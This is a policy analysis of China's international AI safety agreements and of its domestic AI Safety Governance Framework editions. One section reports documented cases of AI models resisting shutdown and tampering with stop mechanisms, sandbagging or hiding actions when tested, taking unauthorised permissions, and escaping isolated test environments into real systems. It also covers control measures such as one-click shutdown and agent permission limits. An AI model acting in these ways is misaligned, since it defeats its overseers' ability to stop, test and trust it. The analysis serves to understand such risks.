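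**Relations with the host.** China's relations with the host country might explain which declarations it endorses. An official statement points to such relations, but it comes from India and concerns only China's attendance. Before the New Delhi summit had adopted a declaration, Pratik Mathur, India's consul general in Shanghai, called China's participation a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*. Both texts that China did not endorse in 2024 came from meetings in Seoul, which could suggest that relations with South Korea mattered. But Britain co-chaired one of those meetings and the Netherlands the other, and China had endorsed the texts from their own earlier meetings at Bletchley and in The Hague. Two meetings in one city in one year are also too few to support much of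 a conclusion.

China attended the second day in Seoul and had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, but it did not sign. The severe-risk thresholds and the summit's format remain the better explanations, but their effects can't be separated because China faced both at once. Separating them would require a case where China faced only one, such as a threshold proposal from a body whose agenda it had helped set. Until then, the record doesn't establish that China rejected severe-risk thresholds or that it was shut out.

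## What has China agreed on AI safety with France, Britain, the United States and others?

In May 2024, China and France agreed only in general terms to address the risks of AI. China's agreements with the United States are more specific but narrow. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither agreement with the United States mentions loss of control, and none of the three agreements is legally binding.

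A bilateral text is better evidence of China's priorities than a summit declaration, because China helps write it and can ask for its own wording. It is still a compromise, so a phrase may be missing because the partner disliked it.

### France, Britain and Russia

Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France. The ten-point declaration promotes what Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) translates as "secure, reliable, and trustworthy AI". China's usual list of adjectives ends with "controllable". If the translation is accurate, China's diplomats accepted a text without that word here and again two months later in the UN resolution on capacity-building, so they evidently don't consider it essential.

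China and France promised "effective measures" against the "potential and actual risks" of AI, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) mentions the "potentially harmful effects" of accelerated development and a pledge to "foster the development and safety of AI". "Potential" risks could include loss of control, and a worry about acceleration could apply to frontier models, but the same words could also apply to lost jobs and forged videos. The more specific points in Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* concern flexible rules for a changing technology and the protection of personal data and users' rights.

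Digital Watch quotes Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who took part in drafting the declaration, as saying that the two sides agree on ethics, safety, security and governance "at a fundamental level". Governments can agree at that level without sharing a view of which models are dangerous or what to do about them. France may not have wanted a more specific agreement. The statement from the Paris summit, which it hosted nine months later, omitted catastrophic harm.

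Britain obtained much stronger wording from China at Bletchley Park six months before the French declaration, but in a text with 27 other parties. China's signature there does not show what the two governments have told each other in private or in bilateral statements, including those around the British prime minister's visit in January 2026.

In China's agreements with Russia, AI appears mainly as a field for cooperation. Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued a very long joint statement in May 2024, the same month as the French declaration. Zonebourse's *Qu'est-ce que le partenariat stratégique "nouvelle ère" de Poutine et Xi ?*, which summarises the statement's main points, lists AI among technologies for cooperation, along with software and the internet of things. The dangers in the summary come from American missile defence, precision weapons and military alliances. Two years later,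 Xi and Putin planned cooperation in fields "from artificial intelligence to protecting rare tigers, leopards and pandas", Gulf Today (2026) reports. Press summaries of such long documents show where the emphasis lies, but they may leave out a sentence on AI safety, so they can't prove that Russia and China said nothing about the risks.

### Geneva, and the decision to use nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to the talks in San Francisco the previous November. Before the meeting, SecurityWeek described it as an opening exchange of views.

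Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks, including who attended. The head of the ministry's department for North America led officials from the science and industry ministries, the state economic planner, the CAC and the party's foreign affairs office. The CAC is China's main AI regulator, so its officials heard the American views directly.

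The ministry gave much less detail about the discussion. Each side presented its views on AI risk, the measures it had taken, and its efforts to spread AI through the economy. China asked for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The ministry did not name any specific AI risk, including misuse. The only commitment it recorded was to carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

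Xi and Biden reached a more definite result that November, when they agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yang (2026) notes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that this principle has remained untouched since.

The understanding is more specific than the 2023 Initiative, which asks for human control of AI in general. It specifies that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control. This addresses a catastrophic risk, since one malfunction in an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons might kill millions of people. But the understanding covers only that decision. Software could still judge whether enemy missiles were on their way and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow it. Also, neither government can easily inspect the other's launch procedures.

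Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader agreement that included the same principle. Delegates at the September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul adopted the non-binding text, which promised to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The United States endorsed it, so China can't have held back only because it wanted the same promise from Washington. The rest of the Seoul text probably mattered, since it covered military AI much more widely. With Biden, Xi could accept the nuclear principle alone and present it as an agreement between two equal powers, which he couldn't have done by signing alongside sixty others.

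The governments made little further progress over the next year and a half, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety.

### Two names for one dialogue

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the freeze. On 19 May, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but did not mention any danger.

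The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. The protocol would address misuse, a risk the 2023 Initiative also emphasises. Rivals can agree on this fairly easily because neither wants terrorists to have the technology, and neither has to admit that its own systems might be unsafe.

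By July, the planned agenda was wider. Officials would discuss the risks of both countries' frontier models and the tensions from their competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relies on Reuters. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on trade and the economy.

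The two presidents then approved the dialogue and the incident channel, and each government published its own account of the result. China's is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet.

| Subject | Chinese version | American version |
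|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "In November 2026" | "By November 2026" |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name. Both refer to a "next" exchange, so the governments probably count the talks in New York as the first.

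The American and Chinese names for the dialogue cover the same technology, from chatbots to frontier models. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general because, according to The Korea Times, he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The American name could easily mislead because researchers use the term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, and a dialogue on that subject would almost have to include loss of control.

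The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it kept "AI" in its own text. Two years earlier, France and China had also differed over vocabulary but agreed on one shared text, whereas this time each side kept its own term.

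### What counts as an AI incident?

VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, citing the Russian broadcaster RT, reports that neither government has explained what an AI incident is, how the channel will operate or which agency will use it. The Chinese term, used in the headline of Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), is 人工智能事件. The word 事件 is a neutral term for an event and can refer to an attack as well as a breakdown, whereas 事故 would have meant an accident. The term is broad enough to cover both a criminal who uses AI to shut down a bank and an AI agent that escapes its operators, but the breadth may not be deliberate.

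VietNamNet reported that Bessent's proposal came amid concerns about cyberattacks, misuse of AI in biology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Failures of autonomous systems come closest to loss of control. But neither official version includes this list, so the list doesn't define what officials must report.

*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state-run news site China Economic Net, proposes a similar range of topics for the dialogue: the limits of AI's use, 系统安全可控 ("systems that are safe and controllable"), malicious use and the handling of sudden dangers. It also calls for AI to be 受控于人 ("controlled by people"). It describes disinformation, privacy leaks, algorithmic discrimination and misuse as risks that are already spreading. The commentary is evidence of which topics state media considered acceptable, but it doesn't show what China's negotiators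 had proposed.

Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel is for now only an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing body of technical experts. Both men handle trade, so in an incident they would first need someone to tell them what had happened and whether it was serious. By contrast, the CAC and the science ministry sent their own people to Geneva.

Yang also questions basing the channel on the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, which know where they are and control them through a chain of command. Most AI risk is different because models and their users are spread across the world. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models now handle about two-thirds of the usage from what the company calls the Global South. A dangerous incident could therefore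 begin with a user in a third country, and the damage might be done before either Bessent or He heard of it.

This is a good argument against relying on the channel for early warning, but a hotline could still prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would urgently want to know whether Washington had ordered it. Washington could quickly call to explain that a test had gone wrong. Bessent described the dialogue partly in these terms, saying in New York on 10 November that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

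In the same speech, Bessent gave the fullest official account of what the dialogue might discuss. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". In July, the 2026 Chair's Statement had left out testing before release. If Chinese officials discuss it with the Americans, China will have gone further in private talks than in its own conference text. But this is what one American official expected, and the two sides jointly announced only that they would exchange views on "risks and benefits".

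### Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had used similar words at the White House in September, when he called this a matter of both "capability and responsibility" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Repeating the clause to Trump in person showed that Xi uses it with the United States as well as at conferences and with developing countries. The published summary of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't specify which systems or safeguards he had in mind.

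At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports. He also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi's request for coordination between two countries conflicts less than it seems to with Trump's rejection of global rules. Trump had already agreed to an incident channel, which requires no such rules. His objection applies much more directly to Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference, which called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

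Trump's own statements give more reason to doubt how much he wanted from the bilateral talks. Before the September summit, during that month's dispute over slowing AI, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. After the summit, he said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed its name, VietNamNet reports. He also ruled out sharing American advances with China.

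The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had not yet published its own account, so the American side of that pledge was known only from China's. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese ministry's version, although it records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence". Three days before the meeting, the American commerce department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing was considering countermeasures.

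It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and The Korea Times took the promised exchange to be the presidents' own meeting. On that reading, the exchange took place, since Xi raised AI safety there. But the presidents discussed the subject only briefly, and news reports from the summit don't establish that officials held a working session on testing or incidents. The presidents' next chance to discuss the subject was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

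Xi, Trump and Putin also met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration. In Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, though the declaration was an obvious place to repeat the November 2024 understanding and extend it to Russia. The principle remains an agreement between China and the United States, and the omission doesn't mean that either has abandoned it.

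### Does China say more to one partner than to many?

China has accepted more specific measures with the United States than with larger groups, but weaker descriptions of the danger.

| Text or meeting | Frontier risk or loss of control | Obligation or channel |
|---|---|---|
| French–Chinese declaration, May 2024 | General "potential and actual risks" in press reports | General promise of measures |
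| Xi–Putin statements, May 2024 and May 2026 | Neither in press summaries | Cooperation on AI technology |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | "AI technology risks", none named | Exchange of views |
| Xi–Biden understanding, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions only | Political commitment, no channel |
| US–China outcomes, September 2026 | "Risks" and "incidents", undefined | Dialogue and incident channel |
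| Xi–Trump meeting, November 2026 | Human control, in Xi's words | No new mechanism in the Chinese account |

The nuclear understanding and the incident channel are the best evidence that China will agree to more with one partner than with many. The 2026 Chair's Statement calls for international crisis management but doesn't specify who would take part, while the incident channel has two known governments and, by Yang's account, two known officials. But a channel between two countries is much easier to set up than one among a hundred, so China's willingness to create one with Washington doesn't necessarily mean it dislikes larger arrangements.

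At Bletchley, China and 28 other parties endorsed a text that warned of "issues of control" and catastrophic harm. The US–China outcomes of September 2026 contain no comparable passage on loss of control, even though frontier systems had become far more capable by then. Rivals may find such language harder to agree on because each could use it against the other's companies. Or the negotiators may have thought there was no room for it in a short list of results from a state visit, which also had to cover subjects other than AI.

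American and Chinese experts have discussed loss of control more directly in unofficial talks. In November 2025, more than 30 of them met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue on AI and international security, where they worked through specific scenarios and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), this improved their mutual understanding of terms related to "loss of control". The incident channel will need similar work on definitions, because officials in Washington and Beijing have to know which events qualify before deciding whether to call.

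## What does China's domestic safety framework say about loss of control?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control in more detail than any of China's own international proposals, and each edition presents the danger as more immediate. In 2024, the committee described an AI that might one day try to seize control from humans. In 2026, it described models that had already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real systems. The Framework is guidance, and loss of control is only one of many risks it covers.

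### How the Framework is built

TC260 releases each edition during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The first came out in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), and the third in Jinan on 14 September 2026. The CAC guides the work, but many other organisations contribute. The second edition's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei alongside laboratories and universities, according to Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, counts 26 organisations behind the third edition.

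The third edition has five main parts:

1. Principles, which set the general aims.
2. A classification of risks. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and secondary risks from its wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.
3. Technical countermeasures, with one set for each class of risk.
4. Governance measures, such as supervised trials in which regulators tolerate some mistakes.
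5. Guidelines for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

The framework pairs risks with countermeasures. In the first edition, for example, TC260 warned that AI could help people misuse weapons technology. As countermeasures, it told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training and to track what customers ultimately use a system for.

The drafters have kept this structure but changed some of its parts. The first edition had no class of secondary risks, and its guidelines addressed four groups, from developers to the general public. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, explains that the second edition added secondary risks and rearranged the guidelines by stage in a system's life. The third edition has annexes on risk grading, agents and trustworthy AI. In the Chinese text, the agent annex is nine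 pages long, three times the length of the grading annex.

### One sentence at the end of the list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes in traditional views of employment, fertility and education. A single sentence describes an AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The official English translation states that "there is a risk" of this, but the Chinese text is more cautious and says only that it is not ruled out (不排除).

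Some of the five steps are more useful to an engineer than others. Testers can check whether a model obtains computing power without permission or copies itself to another server. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, and the danger doesn't depend on it, since a program that keeps copying itself would be hard to stop even if it weren't conscious. The framework also doesn't explain why an AI would seek power, so developers can't tell which systems to worry about.

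The remedies were no more specific. The first measure TC260 listed against ethical risks was to filter training data and check outputs, which might reduce bias in a hiring tool but would do little to stop a system that was copying itself.

TC260 was much more precise about catastrophic misuse than about loss of control. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skills that non-experts need to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it proposed the measures on training data and end use specifically for such weapons. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, credited the first edition with substantial treatment of frontier risks. That description fits the passage on weapons better than the sentence on loss of control.

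The English text of the first edition also uses "loss of control" earlier, in a less dramatic sense, to refer to failures of AI systems in finance, energy or transport after improper use or an outside attack. A self-driving car disabled by hackers is out of control in this sense, even though it isn't competing with anyone for power.

### A sudden leap, and an off switch

The second edition's passage on loss of control adds the possibility of a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This matters because most safety rules assume gradual progress. If models improve a little each year, regulators can test each one and tighten the safeguards before the next. A leap could make a system too capable for its safeguards between two rounds of tests.

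TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its principles, which none of the four principles of 2024 had mentioned. Sheehan and Singer report that loss of control comes first in the second edition's annex on trustworthy AI. The annex calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it crosses a limit.

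That is more practical than the human-control clause of the 2023 Initiative and close to the "stop button" that Zhang Jun described to the Security Council two years earlier. But a rule that humans must have the final decision could also apply to a bank's loan software, so the annex isn't only about very capable AI.

The second edition's passage on weapons uses "loss of control" in yet another sense. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The risk is that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people, even if the AI does exactly what its user wants. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civil and military uses.

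The drafters worried that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. They proposed excluding sensitive data from training, the same countermeasure they had used in 2024. It is less suited to this danger, because a model can look up a document it never saw in training. Limits on what the system may search would be a better fit.

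Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the second edition. In his explanation, which Sheehan and Singer translate from Chinese, he wrote that it had brought existential risks from AI "into policy considerations". He meant both weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

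### From forecasts to incident reports

In the preface to the third edition, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. The committee is less definite about the consequences. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control (掌控).

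That sentence in the preface is about the technology's development possibly escaping control, so it isn't a finding that AI systems are already escaping human control.

The evidence about individual models comes later, under inherent risks. A model may break rules in order to complete a task, TC260 warns. It may take permissions and resources that nobody has given it, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" then describes cases of three kinds:

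- Some models carried on with a task after a user had told them to shut down, and interfered with the means of stopping them.
- Some recognised that they were being tested, and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems in order to improve their scores.

The explanation of the danger has changed as much as the evidence. In 2024 the drafters imagined an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power. The models in the box broke rules to finish a task or score well, which required neither self-awareness nor a desire for power. Engineers can act on this explanation, for instance by checking which shortcuts a model's training rewards. TC260 also points to training, attributing unreliable safety mechanisms to insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐), which leaves a model unable to absorb safety rules properly.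 Rebecca Arcesati had doubted that Xi's remarks in July showed concern about alignment, but the Framework's drafters plainly had it in mind. The "safety rules" could, however, include political ones.

TC260 takes its cases from industry reports and doesn't name a model or a company. The last kind of case closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese models have had similar problems. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column in The Korea Times, cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a gap in an isolated environment during cybersecurity testing. The column also quotes Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, who suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", though the third edition of the framework already addresses such risks.

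The box ends with the problems such behaviour raises for an AI's 操作可控性 ("operational controllability"), its 可中断性 ("interruptibility") and the validity of safety tests. "Controllable" had been a vague word in Chinese policy since 2017, but here TC260 gives it a technical meaning by pairing it with the ability to interrupt a running system.

The cases also cast doubt on two of TC260's remedies, one-click control and testing. One-click control works only if the model doesn't interfere with the switch, and regulators learn less from tests if a model can recognise them and behave differently. China depends heavily on both remedies because its approach to AI relies on technical standards, security assessments and outside testing, as CNA explains. Engineers could put the switch where the model can't reach it, and testers could make their tests harder to recognise, but a developer would have to show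 that each measure worked.

### Loss of control in all three classes of risk

In 2024, the framework listed loss of control in the severe sense only once, at the end of the risks from using AI. By 2026, TC260 had included versions of it in every class of risk. It classifies a model's tendency to evade its safeguards as an inherent risk. Under application risks, it describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms an intention to attack a computer network and carries out the attack by itself. In serious cases, the committee says, this could cause large cyber incidents without warning. The introduction to the classification adds escape from human control (脱离人类控制) as a possible secondary risk.

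The split makes sense because different people can act at each stage. Developers can change how they train a model, companies can limit what an agent can access, and governments can prepare for a failure that spreads. But it also makes the Framework harder to read. The Framework also uses 失控 ("loss of control") for a single robot (单体失控) that malfunctions in a warehouse and sets off a chain of accidents, so a search for the term turns up passages about anything from a broken machine to a danger to humanity.

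The largest structural change in 2026 was to list agents and embodied AI (robots, vehicles and other machines with AI in them) separately. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains the reason in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He says that in the internet age people carried practices and information from the real world into cyberspace, whereas agents act in cyberspace and affect the real world.

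Principle 1.5 of the third edition, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", covers, in order, agents whose behaviour gets out of control; laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response; the prevention of misuse; and AI that always remains under human control. Xi had listed the same things in the same order at the World AI Conference two months earlier. TC260's preface also presents the new edition as part of the search for answers to AI's four "questions of the times", evidently the four questions that opened Xi's speech. TC260 is a committee under the CAC and could hardly have left out Xi's wording, so the principle is weak evidence of what the committee's experts think. The box on misbehaving models is better evidence, because nothing in Xi's speech required it.

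Two shorter passages directly address the gravest risks. In 2024, the framework's first principle promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). In the paragraph above that principle, TC260 calls for active study (研究) of agreed norms (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. "Study" is a cautious verb, and the paragraph doesn't propose any norms.

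| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence | Adds reported cases of models that evaded shutdown, tests and isolation |
| Place among the principles | None | A principle on preventing loss of control | Principle 1.5, which begins with agents and ends with human control |
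| Self-improvement | Not in the passage on loss of control | Possible leap | "Self-accelerating" trend already visible |
| Catastrophic risk | AI lowers the skills needed for weapons | Weapons knowledge may reach terrorists | Study of agreed norms; threats to human survival |
| Means of control | Data filtering and output checks, for ethical risks in general | Circuit breakers and one-click control; humans decide last | Monitoring, warning and emergency response; separate rules for agents |
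| Grading | Of AI systems, as a concept only | Of risks, in five levels | Five levels, with detailed rules for each sector |

### How to grade an agent

In SESEC's translation, the five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. TC260 chooses between them mainly by 应用场景 (where people use the system), 智能化水平 (its level of intelligence) and 应用规模 (how widely people use it). The level then determines how strict the safeguards should be.

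Suppose an electricity company buys an AI agent to plan repairs on a city's grid. At first the agent reads fault reports and suggests a schedule, which an engineer accepts or changes. The setting is serious because mistakes can cut power to hospitals. But the agent decides nothing by itself, and only one company uses it. A regulator might reasonably call the risk "moderate" or "considerable".

A year later the company lets the agent switch equipment on and off, and every other supplier in the province buys it too. The setting hasn't changed, but the agent now works with more independence and on a larger scale. One error could spread across the province before an engineer noticed, so "major" would be a fair grade even if the underlying model were the same.

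These grades are only illustrative. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the system to their own industries, and Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 version "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after that version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, which could make grades more consistent.

The agent annex adds safeguards that the company could apply straight away. According to OhmyNews, it has four main requirements:

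- Every agent has its own identity. The company can then find out which agent opened a switch.
- An agent has only the permissions it needs. This one could read data from the whole grid but operate only the equipment under repair.
- A person approves high-risk operations, such as cutting power to a district.
- When an agent retires, the company withdraws its credentials and clears away any processes that are still running.

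OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires staff, delegates authority to them and handles their departure. The last requirement matters because a forgotten process with valid credentials could keep acting after everyone believed the agent was gone. All four requirements depend on technical limits that the agent can't change. An employee usually knows it is wrong to borrow a manager's password, but TC260 warns of models that take permissions without authorisation.

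The three factors suit a system in use better than a new model in a laboratory. Before release, a model has no customers and no setting beyond the laboratory, so two of the factors would be low however capable it was. Yet harm can begin in testing, as the intrusion into Hugging Face did. The third factor, level of intelligence, could still raise the grade, but the Chinese term is also commonly used for how far a factory has automated its work, so it may measure how independently a system does a particular job rather than whether it has dangerous abilities. TC260's list of factors is open-ended (it closes with 等, "and so on"), so a regulator could add one for dangerous abilities.

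### Export controls as a safety risk

The inherent risks in the third edition also include a very different one, supply disruption. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to create obstacles to development, which may cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The accusation, plainly aimed at the United States, was already in the first edition, but the English text there worded it as a possibility ("may use") and didn't mention services.

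There is a real safety problem here, since a hospital whose foreign supplier stops sending updates could be left with an unsafe system. But most of the complaint is about economic development, and it fits under this heading only because *anquan* covers national security as well as technical safety. TC260 doesn't object to export controls in general. In 2024 it told developers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models abroad.

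OhmyNews considers this the most remarkable item in the edition. It also reports that the annex on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentary argues that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while Chinese officials fear it escaping the order of state and society and count American controls among the causes. This comparison explains why the Framework covers both political content and carbon emissions. But it doesn't fully fit the third edition, because the box on misbehaving models addresses the danger that the commentary calls American.

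Sheehan and Singer describe a fear that joins the two, that AI could escape human control and "therefore the [Communist] party's". Chinese leaders thus have a reason to prevent loss of control that doesn't depend on concern for humanity as a whole.

### Do the passages reflect official thinking?

The answer depends partly on whom the Framework is for. A text for foreign readers might contain warnings that Beijing thought they wanted to hear. In her Korea Times column, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the English version of the third edition was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". But the first two editions also had official English translations, and Sheehan and Singer still concluded that the second was mainly for readers in China. They pointed out that TC260 released it at a domestic event rather than waiting a week for a UN meeting, where it would have had a larger foreign audience, and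 that the first edition had already led to domestic standards. Their argument applies equally to the third edition, which also came out during Cybersecurity Week.

Even a sincere warning may have low priority. The second edition covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the party ranks them. They point out that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control of human-level AI medium to low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the third edition. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their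 mind".

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. The third edition supports his claim of agreement, since its cases are the same ones that worry Western researchers. The models' safety has improved less than the documents have. Concordia AI also monitors frontier models, and a May 2026 report listed in its *AI Safety in China* found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

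The CAC also has a bureaucratic reason to publish a new edition every September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the agency keeps its influence over AI policy through these updates. That gives it an interest in finding something new to add each year. This might explain the pace of the updates and some of the framework's length, but not why the drafters chose models that resist shutdown over a safer subject.

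The main objection to the Framework is that it isn't binding, so a company could ignore every passage on loss of control without breaking the law. Wen accepts that it isn't mandatory. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, he calls it a ruler (尺子) that regulators can measure companies against. He expects companies to follow it for that reason, and because it may win customers' trust.

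TC260's record supports Wen up to a point. Sheehan and Singer report that the committee published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework four months after its first edition, and that some of these standards were in force by October 2025. But the finished standards they mention cover labels on AI-generated content, which do nothing to keep a model under control. A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be much more relevant. Chinese authorities had begun drafting one by September 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, and Tse said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

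## How is the domestic safety system presented abroad, and what in it is binding?

Chinese officials present the domestic AI safety system to foreign audiences as the practical side of China's international proposals. But most of the system's provisions on loss of control are non-binding guidance, and in September 2026 officials were still drafting the first mandatory standard on AI agents. The rules already binding on frontier developers mainly cover the outputs of services they offer to the public.

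### How the two levels are joined

TC260 issued Framework 1.0 to implement the 2023 Initiative, and the CAC has published every edition in Chinese and English. In the CAC's announcement of the second edition, reproduced by Geopolitechs, an official from the national computer emergency response centre said the edition would help advance cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms". It listed the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as places to develop global rules.

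TC260 added WAICO to principle 1.4 of Framework 3.0, calling it an "authoritative, open" platform for cooperation on AI safety governance. The 2026 Chair's Statement had not listed safety among WAICO's purposes, so the Framework describes a new role for it, but TC260 is a Chinese standards committee and can't assign tasks to a treaty organisation. The rest of the principle, on aligning development strategies, rules and technical standards, repeats Xi's fourth proposal in Shanghai almost word for word.

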